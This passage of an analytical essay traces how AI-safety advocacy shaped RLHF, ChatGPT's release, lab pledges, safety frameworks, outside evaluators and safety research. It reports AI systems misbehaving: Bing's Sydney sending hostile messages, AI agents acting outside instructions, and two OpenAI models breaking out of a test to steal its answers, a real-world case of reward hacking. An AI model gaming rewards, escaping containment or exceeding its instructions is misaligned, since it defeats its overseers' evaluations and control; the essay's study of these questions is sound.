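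Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's usual approach of training agents by reinforcement learning in virtual worlds. Ngo doubts that they meant it, since anyone afraid of reinforcement learning had good reason not to pioneer RLHF. But someone could sincerely fear the usual approach and still accept RLHF, in which reinforcement learning is a short final stage with a penalty for straying far from the model that learned to predict text. Irving himself seems to have felt some tension. He later joined the British government's AI safety institute, and wrote that he thought the arguments for safety work inside labs were often correct but had found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

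Anthropic's first paper, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (2021), described an assistant meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues borrowed those three words for InstructGPT. Ngo objects that general assistants hardly existed then, so Anthropic was inventing one in order to align it rather than making an existing one safer, and the result was a predecessor of Claude. In 2022 Anthropic published its own version trained with RLHF.

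All three labs therefore built their assistants on work by a few people who had known one another at OpenAI. These researchers had justified RLHF as a first step towards overseeing machines smarter than the people supervising them. For the next step, Christiano hoped to have people judge hard tasks with the help of AI, while Irving wanted two AI systems to debate in front of a human judge. Ngo says that, to a first approximation, this next step "never came". Anthropic, for example, later replaced many of the human judges with AI.

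Even so, Sam Marks thinks RLHF was the right place to start. If researchers had gone directly to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the debate was helping or whether the result came entirely from the human choices. This is good scientific practice and explains why they needed to try RLHF, but it doesn't explain why they needed to try it on the largest models available.

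In "Safetywashing" (2024), Ren and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap across the whole field. One of them said in a comment on *What just happened?* that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested were highly correlated with general capability, including those that measure how well a model satisfies human preferences. They recommended that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report this correlation rather than just argue that the benchmark is relevant.

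More capable models tend to give better answers, so they score well on human preference even if nobody has done any safety research on them. A correlation between capability and preference scores is therefore better evidence of what the benchmarks measure than of what safety researchers contributed. InstructGPT shows that preference can also improve without a matching gain in capability. People preferred the answers of its smallest version to those of GPT-3, a model over a hundred times its size, and RLHF initially made the models worse at several standard tests. RLHF seems to have made the abilities that GPT-3 already had much easier to use. If so, it affected the speed of AI progress mainly through customers and investors.

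### What did RLHF add to ChatGPT?

In early 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important to AI companies' profits, that imitation worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would do it. He compared avoiding RLHF in order to slow AI down to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people would hate taxes more. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, challenged the defence in the comments.

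Habryka was baffled to read this just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He wrote that he had been telling safety researchers for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. He recalled Christiano replying that if this were true, people who cared more about products would already be working on it, but Habryka said he might be misremembering.

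Christiano answered that several other things had changed. The underlying model had improved a good deal since 2020. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users and made it easy for anyone to try, whereas GPT-3 was a tool for programmers. Most people had also not noticed how good language models had become. He believed a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have caused nearly the same excitement.

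Two OpenAI models from 2022 allow something close to a direct test of this. OpenAI sold one that it had trained by imitation, and a few days before ChatGPT it released another trained with RLHF. In comparisons Christiano had seen, the RLHF model was only modestly better. A reader who had tried the imitation model in several small Turing tests found it unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better at conversation from its first day. Both observations are weak evidence, because OpenAI warned that its models might also differ in their training data.

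Habryka thought he had found better evidence that February, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began sending users hostile and unhinged messages. He argued that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF and that the result was not commercially viable. But Sydney is poor evidence for either side. Habryka was relying on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen about how Microsoft had trained it, which *What just happened?* repeats as fact. Even if the guess is right, Microsoft may simply have trained Sydney badly. One commenter noted that it repeated itself in a way that OpenAI's imitation model and Google's LaMDA, another chatbot trained without RLHF, did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users were deliberately filling the search results with text to provoke it.

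The InstructGPT figures are better evidence, and they suggest that each man was partly right. A model that loses nearly three-quarters of its comparisons is noticeably worse, which is hard to reconcile with Christiano's "nearly as well". But most people who visited ChatGPT in December 2022 had never used a good chatbot, so the supervised model might have impressed them almost as much. Another commenter suggested that RLHF matters more for preventing bad answers than for producing good ones, and that this decides whether a company dares to release a product. But when Ouyang and colleagues tested models with prompts designed to provoke offensive text, the supervised model was the least offensive, perhaps because its answers were short or poor.

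Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about who else would have done the work. Habryka pointed out that no other lab had set up RLHF independently. He didn't count Anthropic, which he regarded as largely the same people. Sparrow is weak evidence against his point, because Irving led it. Christiano replied that Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done RLHF or something equally good without being urged to. Schulman had also invented the algorithm OpenAI used for the third step of RLHF. Habryka thought Schulman cared enough about safety that a forceful argument might have stopped him, but Christiano doubted it.

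This argument risks double counting. As Habryka noted, safety researchers had justified RLHF as valuable work that might not happen without them, and some of the same people now said that its commercial effects would have happened anyway. Christiano's position is more consistent. He says he always expected RLHF to arrive, and that doing it sooner let people start earlier on harder problems. But that also made the products arrive sooner, and both effects should be counted. The objection to his work that he found most convincing is that the more advanced methods he had hoped to build on RLHF turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he expected, so researchers might have lost little by waiting.

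### From dollars to weeks

The two men went on to put numbers on their disagreement. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by $10 billion, at a time when the total for 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion. That is a rise of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano accepted the figure on this broad definition of investment, and converted it into time:

| Estimate | What it covers | How much sooner AGI arrives |
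|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in AI investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The same rise for a single year | Less than 1 week |
| Christiano | OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT, including some effects on the race | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |

Habryka's figure is higher partly because he multiplied the effect of the extra money by three to five. He considered this money unusually harmful because he thought much of it would go directly towards AGI rather than ordinary applications. If the effect is proportional, this raises Christiano's estimate of 1 to 2 weeks to about 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka reached 8 to 16 weeks by also including a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least 4 to 8 weeks.

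Christiano reached his estimate of a few days by a different method. He guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over four years, and three-tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days. He put himself among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

The highest estimate of what this research did is roughly ten times the lowest, partly because the two measure different things. One covers a single person's contribution up to 2020, and the other covers a method that dozens of people developed, along with the product that made it famous. The rest of the gap comes mostly from different assumptions about whether someone else would soon have done the work and whether imitation would have been good enough.

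The conversion from money to time is also very uncertain. If progress were proportional to spending, 2 to 5 percent more money in a year would add one to two and a half weeks of progress, and the same increase sustained for ten years would add 10 to 26 weeks. Christiano's lower figures presumably reflect diminishing returns, but nobody has measured how quickly the returns diminish. Habryka's $10 billion is a guess too. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

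It is more useful to ask, as Christiano suggested, how much investment ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long. He expected that people would eventually discover how good language models were, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. That happened in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same rush of investment on the same date without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT started the rush at most 15 weeks early, and AGI will arrive early by less than that. This makes the top of Habryka's range look too high. But OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with RLHF, and without ChatGPT it might have released the model quietly to programmers, and the rush could have started much later.

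These calculations leave out most of what people fear about a race. Habryka worried less about the weeks they count than about Google and Microsoft entering the race, because he considered them less careful than the labs already in the lead and thought they would make regulation harder. One reply was that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that a frightened public might demand regulation. The calculations also leave out the value of what safety researchers learned from RLHF.

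The largest omission is the models themselves. Cottier guessed that GPT-3 sped up rival work on language models at Google and DeepMind by six months. Even if the safety-minded people who helped build GPT-3 account for only a tenth of that, their share is about two and a half weeks. AGI may not arrive that much sooner, since other things may hold it back. But the figure is several times the few days that Christiano attributed to his own work, which fits his view that scaling did more harm than human feedback.

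## Did advocacy change how AI companies behave?

By 2023 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had made promises that few other technology companies would consider. Between them, they had asked for an ethics board, put a nonprofit in charge of a business and named conditions under which they would stop training new models. People who feared superintelligence wrote or demanded most of these promises, so the link to advocacy is seldom in doubt. It is much harder to show that a lab ever gave up money, speed or control to keep a promise.

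### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders set two unusual conditions when they sold the company to Google in January 2014. Google had to create an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. An article about the two companies in 1843 magazine describes a further agreement that gave the board control of any AGI DeepMind built. These commitments required very little of Google at the time, because DeepMind was best known for a program that played Atari games.

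The board seems to have met only once, at SpaceX in 2015, and Hassabis later suspected Musk and Hoffman of using that meeting to plan a competitor. Google never published a list of members, and there is no public sign that the board delayed or stopped any research.

DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating with Google for more legal independence. They proposed a structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control AGI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind had lost more than £450 million in 2019 alone, which Google covered. The founders had far less bargaining power than in 2014, when several rich buyers wanted their company.

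### OpenAI's charter and Open Philanthropy's seat

OpenAI's founders wanted its board to be able to stop a dangerous release. In November 2015, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Musk replied that he thought the plan for paying people muddied their incentives, and suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit.

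OpenAI went further in its April 2018 charter. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

Keeping this promise would be enormously expensive, but OpenAI alone decides whether it applies. OpenAI must judge that a rival is careful, shares its values, is close to AGI and is ahead. When the leading labs are a few months apart, it can reasonably deny almost any time that a rival is ahead. OpenAI has never invoked the promise, although Anthropic's leaders have been predicting since early 2025 that extremely powerful AI could arrive within about two years.

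OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, kept the nonprofit's board in control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would therefore reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that hardly any company reaches.

Open Philanthropy paid OpenAI $30 million over three years from 2017. When it announced the grant, it said it expected the main benefits to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Karnofsky's board seat was the most important part of that partnership, but no public record shows that he changed a decision in that role. He left in 2021, after his wife co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year. Her vote to dismiss Altman in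 2023 is the most visible event that anyone could trace to the grant, though only loosely.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The first public test of OpenAI's caution came on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version, along with a paper and some code for generating text. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse.

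OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such models might do. The announcement clearly shows the advocates' influence. It quoted the charter's forecast that safety concerns would reduce what OpenAI published, and its seven named contributors included Dario and Daniela Amodei and Miles Brundage, who had come from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. But the danger it described was fake text rather than a machine that people could not control.

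In May OpenAI settled on what it called staged release, publishing larger versions at intervals and lending the biggest ones to selected research partners.

| 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | OpenAI withheld the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Partners got access to larger versions |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2 |
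| November | 1.56 billion | 100% | OpenAI released the full model |

OpenAI's partners turned some vague fears into measurements. In August, OpenAI reported that Cornell researchers had found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. By November, the Cornell team had credibility scores out of ten for three model sizes: 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model.

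Other findings were less comforting. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, but conceded that this was too low to rely on. If the detector also mistook 5 percent of human writing for machine output, and one text in a hundred came from a machine, people would have written about five out of every six texts it flagged.

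After nine months, OpenAI had found "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The delay may have worked, but more likely nobody needed protecting, since a half-sized model had been public since August. Two master's students at Brown University also published their own copy of GPT-2 that month to show that a malicious person could do the same. The delay therefore kept a model of this kind out of general circulation for about six months rather than nine.

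#### Did it set a norm?

For a short time, advocacy did change how some AI companies behaved. Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, held back its largest version of GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did the same with Grover, a model they had built to imitate fake news, and AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own system. Others refused, including Salesforce, which published its model in full. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had first criticised OpenAI, arguing that these models were not dangerous. When Salesforce published its own, he argued that they were dangerous and that openness would help people guard against them.

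Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noticed that both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps, because the software's maker can write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone automatically. No such patch can make readers able to recognise machine-written text, so publication may help attackers more in AI than in software. Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same work. They argued that a researcher should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?", which is close to the rule Ngo later proposed for joining a race.

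*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that those who knew more about AI safety or gave it a higher priority were more likely to favour ethical review before publication. Advocacy may have persuaded them, or cautious people may have been more interested in safety to begin with.

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) points out that OpenAI broke with custom twice, first by delaying GPT-2 and then a year later by selling access to GPT-3 instead of releasing it. From then on, a lab that kept its models private was protecting its revenue as well as the public, and outsiders could no longer tell which motive mattered more. Staged release kept some supporters, but it was fragile. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI tried a version of it in 2022 with its image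 generator, Stable Diffusion, and the model leaked 12 days after the company first offered access.

#### Was it a publicity stunt?

Some researchers questioned OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 at the time. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that the February announcement "catapulted" OpenAI into the public eye. Etzioni, whose own institute had copied the method, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, argued that withholding GPT-2 mostly hindered people trying to detect fake text, because the model was the best tool for detecting it.

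Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the decision as practice. If people ever built AGI, they would need examples of how to handle dangerous research, and somebody had to create the first ones. That is a good reason to practice even on a model that turns out to be harmless. OpenAI also gained attention and new recruits (the announcement ended by advertising jobs), and it gave up very little, because in 2019 it had no product to sell. The decision was probably sincere, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when caution required a larger sacrifice.

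### Two decisions in 2022

Anthropic gave up more by holding back its first chatbot. In a March 2023 statement of its views, the company wrote that it had finished the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. It released Claude to the public that same month, when ChatGPT was already famous. Anthropic could not have known how much it was giving up, but it expected to give up something, and its founders' fear of a race is the only plausible explanation for the decision.

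If a public release of Claude would have set off the same rush that ChatGPT did, the decision to hold it back delayed that rush by three to seven months. That is at least as long as most estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up AI development. But Anthropic was a little-known start-up, and its release might have attracted far less notice than OpenAI's.

On 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to publish it before Stability or someone else did. He thought the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in *Musk v. Altman*, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces part of it on his blog.

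In 2019, OpenAI withheld a language model because strangers might misuse it. Its head was later ready to give away a much stronger model to keep rivals out. This could charitably be called a safety measure, since fewer competitors might mean less of a race, but any market leader would also want fewer competitors. OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time, and it did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025.

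Caution does not appear to have affected the timing of ChatGPT's release either. According to the *Forbes* account that Willison quotes, OpenAI shelved the chatbot that autumn because its staff found it unimpressive, then revived it after other products had failed to catch on internally and Stable Diffusion had excited the market.

### The board uses its power

Willison quotes a *New York Times* report, based on three people familiar with the events, that some of the researchers who went on to found Anthropic first asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out. They failed and left. Karnofsky probably still had his board seat then, so even a member who was close to the researchers and shared their worries did not bring about a change.

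On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, Toner, Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Toner later said that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The dismissal was the real test of the power that the founders had designed in 2015, and the directors used that power knowing it could wreck the company.

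Within five days Altman was back as chief executive, and of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The nonprofit had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, but the staff and Microsoft could take everything valuable elsewhere. Belfield had argued that employees' bargaining power would help them hold labs to ethical standards, but OpenAI's employees used it to defeat the board that was supposed to do that.

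It isn't clear that the dispute was about safety. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust caused it, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. One quarrel did concern the race directly. Toner had co-written a paper on how companies and governments can prove they mean what they say by accepting a loss. The paper praised Anthropic for holding Claude back and criticised the rush that followed ChatGPT, and Altman complained about it. Gwern Branwen thinks the complaint was a pretext for removing Toner, which would have given Altman a temporary majority to choose new directors.

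During those five days the board also asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. This is the closest OpenAI has come to keeping its charter's promise to stop competing with a more careful rival, though nobody has said that the directors had the charter in mind.

#### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over the business. It dropped that proposal in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. That October it completed a different restructuring, which removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and took a stake of about 26 percent. The attorneys general also got OpenAI to agree that directors would consider only the mission when making decisions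 about safety and security.

This may be the largest lasting effect of the promises made in 2015. An ordinary company could have reorganised itself without asking anyone, but OpenAI's founders had created a charity with a stated purpose that public officials could enforce. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion on paper. Still, the investors got rid of the cap on their returns just as it was beginning to matter, and Altman kept his job under directors who had joined after he defeated the old board.

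### What became of the safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous ability and the protections that each required. The original version's key commitment, as quoted by PC Gamer, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the protections were not ready.

Other labs followed quickly. OpenAI published its framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits Anthropic with getting both to do so, and with an idea that later entered state law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how such imitation works. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become "much more interested".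 Amodei has an interest in believing this, but it fits Belfield's point about scarce talent. Governments were also pressing for safety policies. Britain asked the leading labs for theirs before its summit in November 2023, and DeepMind's framework appeared days before the next summit, in Seoul.

The policy made Anthropic spend money but never required it to pause. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of protection for a new model, Claude Opus 4, with tighter security and filters to block help with biological weapons. But eight days before the launch, it had revised the policy so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Mowshowitz complains that requirements changed "when inconvenient".

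#### The 2026 revisions

Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. The previous version set out which protections would keep risk acceptable at each level and committed Anthropic to stop if it could not provide them. Semafor, citing *TIME*, reported one executive's explanation that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

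In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a section of recommendations for the whole industry, a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, and rules for outside reviewers. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. According to *TIME*, Anthropic still promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

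OpenAI had adopted a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. In the same revision, it dropped persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities it tracked. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its list that September.

Anthropic's policy page lists four further versions between February and July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and to the rules on redaction and review. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more about its models. But Anthropic sets the thresholds, changes them and judges whether its models have crossed them, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk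 Report* (2026) shows why this matters. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The new approach can produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to match all the outside participants in its reward programme combined at finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic judged that it met the goal in October, almost three months early, but missing it would not have required the company to stop anything.

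#### A pause without a pledge

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to tighten security and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he called six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month gap. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

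Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. As a trial, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Investors did not seem to treat any of this as a sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent that morning. One morning's trading is poor evidence, particularly as rumours were circulating that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours when Nolan wrote, and some experts thought parts of them were probably overblown.

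Early advocacy shaped Amodei, who was working on AI risk by 2016, but he also faced newer pressure. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and on the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices to call for a ban on AI that builds better AI. Since the delay was voluntary, Anthropic can end it at any time.

### Google's weapons pledge

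The campaign against Project Maven, Google's contract with the Pentagon, had nothing to do with superintelligence but is a useful comparison. After 3,000 employees objected, Google let the contract lapse in June 2018, published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, and in October dropped out of the bidding for a large military cloud contract. Belfield thought the protest had paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated, relations between the US military and technology companies.

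This cost Google business within months. No one can show as large an effect from DeepMind's ethics board or OpenAI's charter. The employees had the bargaining power that Belfield described, but some doubted they could rely on it for long. When another secret project, a censored search engine for China, came to light that August, two of them called their position "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

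Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, six years and eight months after making it. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition over AI and the need for democracies to lead. Eleven years earlier, he had made Google promise to keep DeepMind's work away from the military. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted two years and five months, and its executive gave much the same reason for dropping it. Two very different campaigns had produced these written commitments, and the companies dropped both once managers decided that rivals would not be bound by them.

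### Outside assessors

In autumn 2026 the labs began to let outsiders examine their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had given six evaluators from METR the kind of access its employees have, including company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in certain categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

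OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's first results show the value and limits of the arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

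Before the access began, Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that this trust would be misplaced, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release and now heads policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

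Recent incidents probably explain the timing. Dmytro Syzov (2026) writes for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that from late August, news emerged every week or two of AI agents acting outside their instructions, which strengthened calls for independent checks. In the first half of September, Amodei promised to admit evaluators. Later that month Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. The accord can't be the main reason for Anthropic's promise unless Amodei expected it, but it may well be the reason OpenAI followed.

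The incidents and the government did not produce the people who could do outside reviews. Beth Barnes, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, started METR inside Christiano's research centre, and METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Anthropic had written outside review into its policy in February, six months before the run of incidents. Without the early advocates, the labs would probably still have hired outside assessors in 2026, but different ones, since Anthropic's list of evaluators already includes the consulting firm Accenture.

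## Did advocacy change what researchers study and teach?

The advocates also wanted scientists to work on different problems. In 2014 hardly anyone in a computer science department studied how to keep an advanced AI system under control. By 2025 the main AI conferences were publishing more than a thousand papers a year on aligning, interpreting or securing powerful models.

This change may have come from books, letters and research centres, from a few technical papers that gave people something to work on, or from AI systems becoming powerful enough to misbehave in public. Dates help to separate these causes. The campaign began in 2014 and the best-known technical paper came out in 2016, before GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

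### A robot that cleans offices

In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that results from poor design. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, asked where the design goes wrong. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective. Sometimes the objective is right, but people can't afford to check it often enough. And sometimes the system learns badly, from too little data or the wrong data. They described five problems of these kinds and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

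- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to do its job.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to check everything it puts in the bin.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
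- Distributional shift: the robot learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous on a factory floor.

The vase shows how quickly such an example becomes a research problem. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking vases, but can't list everything else it might damage. A more general rule would penalise any change to the room, measured against its state at the start, but then the robot would also try to stop people from moving their own chairs. A better rule would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, which leaves out the changes other people make. But standing still is not always a safe baseline, because it is dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box to stop suddenly.

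Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising an agent for having influence, using a standard measure of how precisely it can control its surroundings. By that measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not press it. The penalty might also lead a robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

Researchers could start experiments on the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" without having an opinion about superintelligence, which is probably why the paper reached the machine-learning field when Bostrom's book had not. The paper cited the book as an example of the public discussion, but argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" and that doing so could make the debate needlessly speculative. It used the field's own vocabulary and proposed experiments for each problem. Four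 of its six authors worked at Google or OpenAI, which made it harder for their colleagues to dismiss the work as philosophy.

Later writers agree that the paper mattered. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark, and *What just happened?* describes it as an early step towards an experimental style of alignment research. But nobody seems to have asked researchers at the time what changed their minds. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the yearly number of safety papers has grown since 2016, which fits the timing of both the paper and AlphaGo. They assume the spread of deep learning explains part of the growth.

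"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drew partly on earlier advocacy. Christiano, who co-wrote it, had been discussing these dangers on LessWrong for six years. Its section on side effects credits an earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents" from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Without the advocates, researchers would still have studied safe exploration and distributional shift, which already had large literatures. Much less had been written about AI systems with the wrong objectives, and I think that work would have taken longer to appear.

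### Accidents outside the laboratory

The most useful criticism of the five problems is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, by Raji and Dobbe (2024), two researchers at the AI Now Institute. They matched three of the problems with real failures and looked at what had gone wrong.

The example chosen for safe exploration was self-driving cars, which companies were in effect testing on the public. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator had been looking at a phone. But US crash investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved but rarely did. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver had a working off switch for the autopilot but relied on the autopilot too much to be ready to use it.

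The other two cases are less like accidents. Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over privacy. Raji and Dobbe use this to argue that a "side effect" may be a harm that a company knowingly imposes on people with less power. A hospital in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept Watson from learning from patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The hospital dropped the adviser before any doctor used it to treat a patient.

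Cases picked to fit a definition can't show how common each kind of failure is, and Amodei and colleagues had said that they supported work on privacy and fairness but were writing about something else. But the criticism does identify a real weakness in the 2016 paper. It treats the designer's intention as the standard and describes how a machine might depart from it, so it is little help when the intention is the problem or when an organisation ignores its own precautions. Recent failures have involved both the machine's behaviour and the organisation's conduct. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test, they were hacking their reward almost exactly as the paper described. They were able to do this because the people running the test had not contained them properly.

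### Which of the terms lasted

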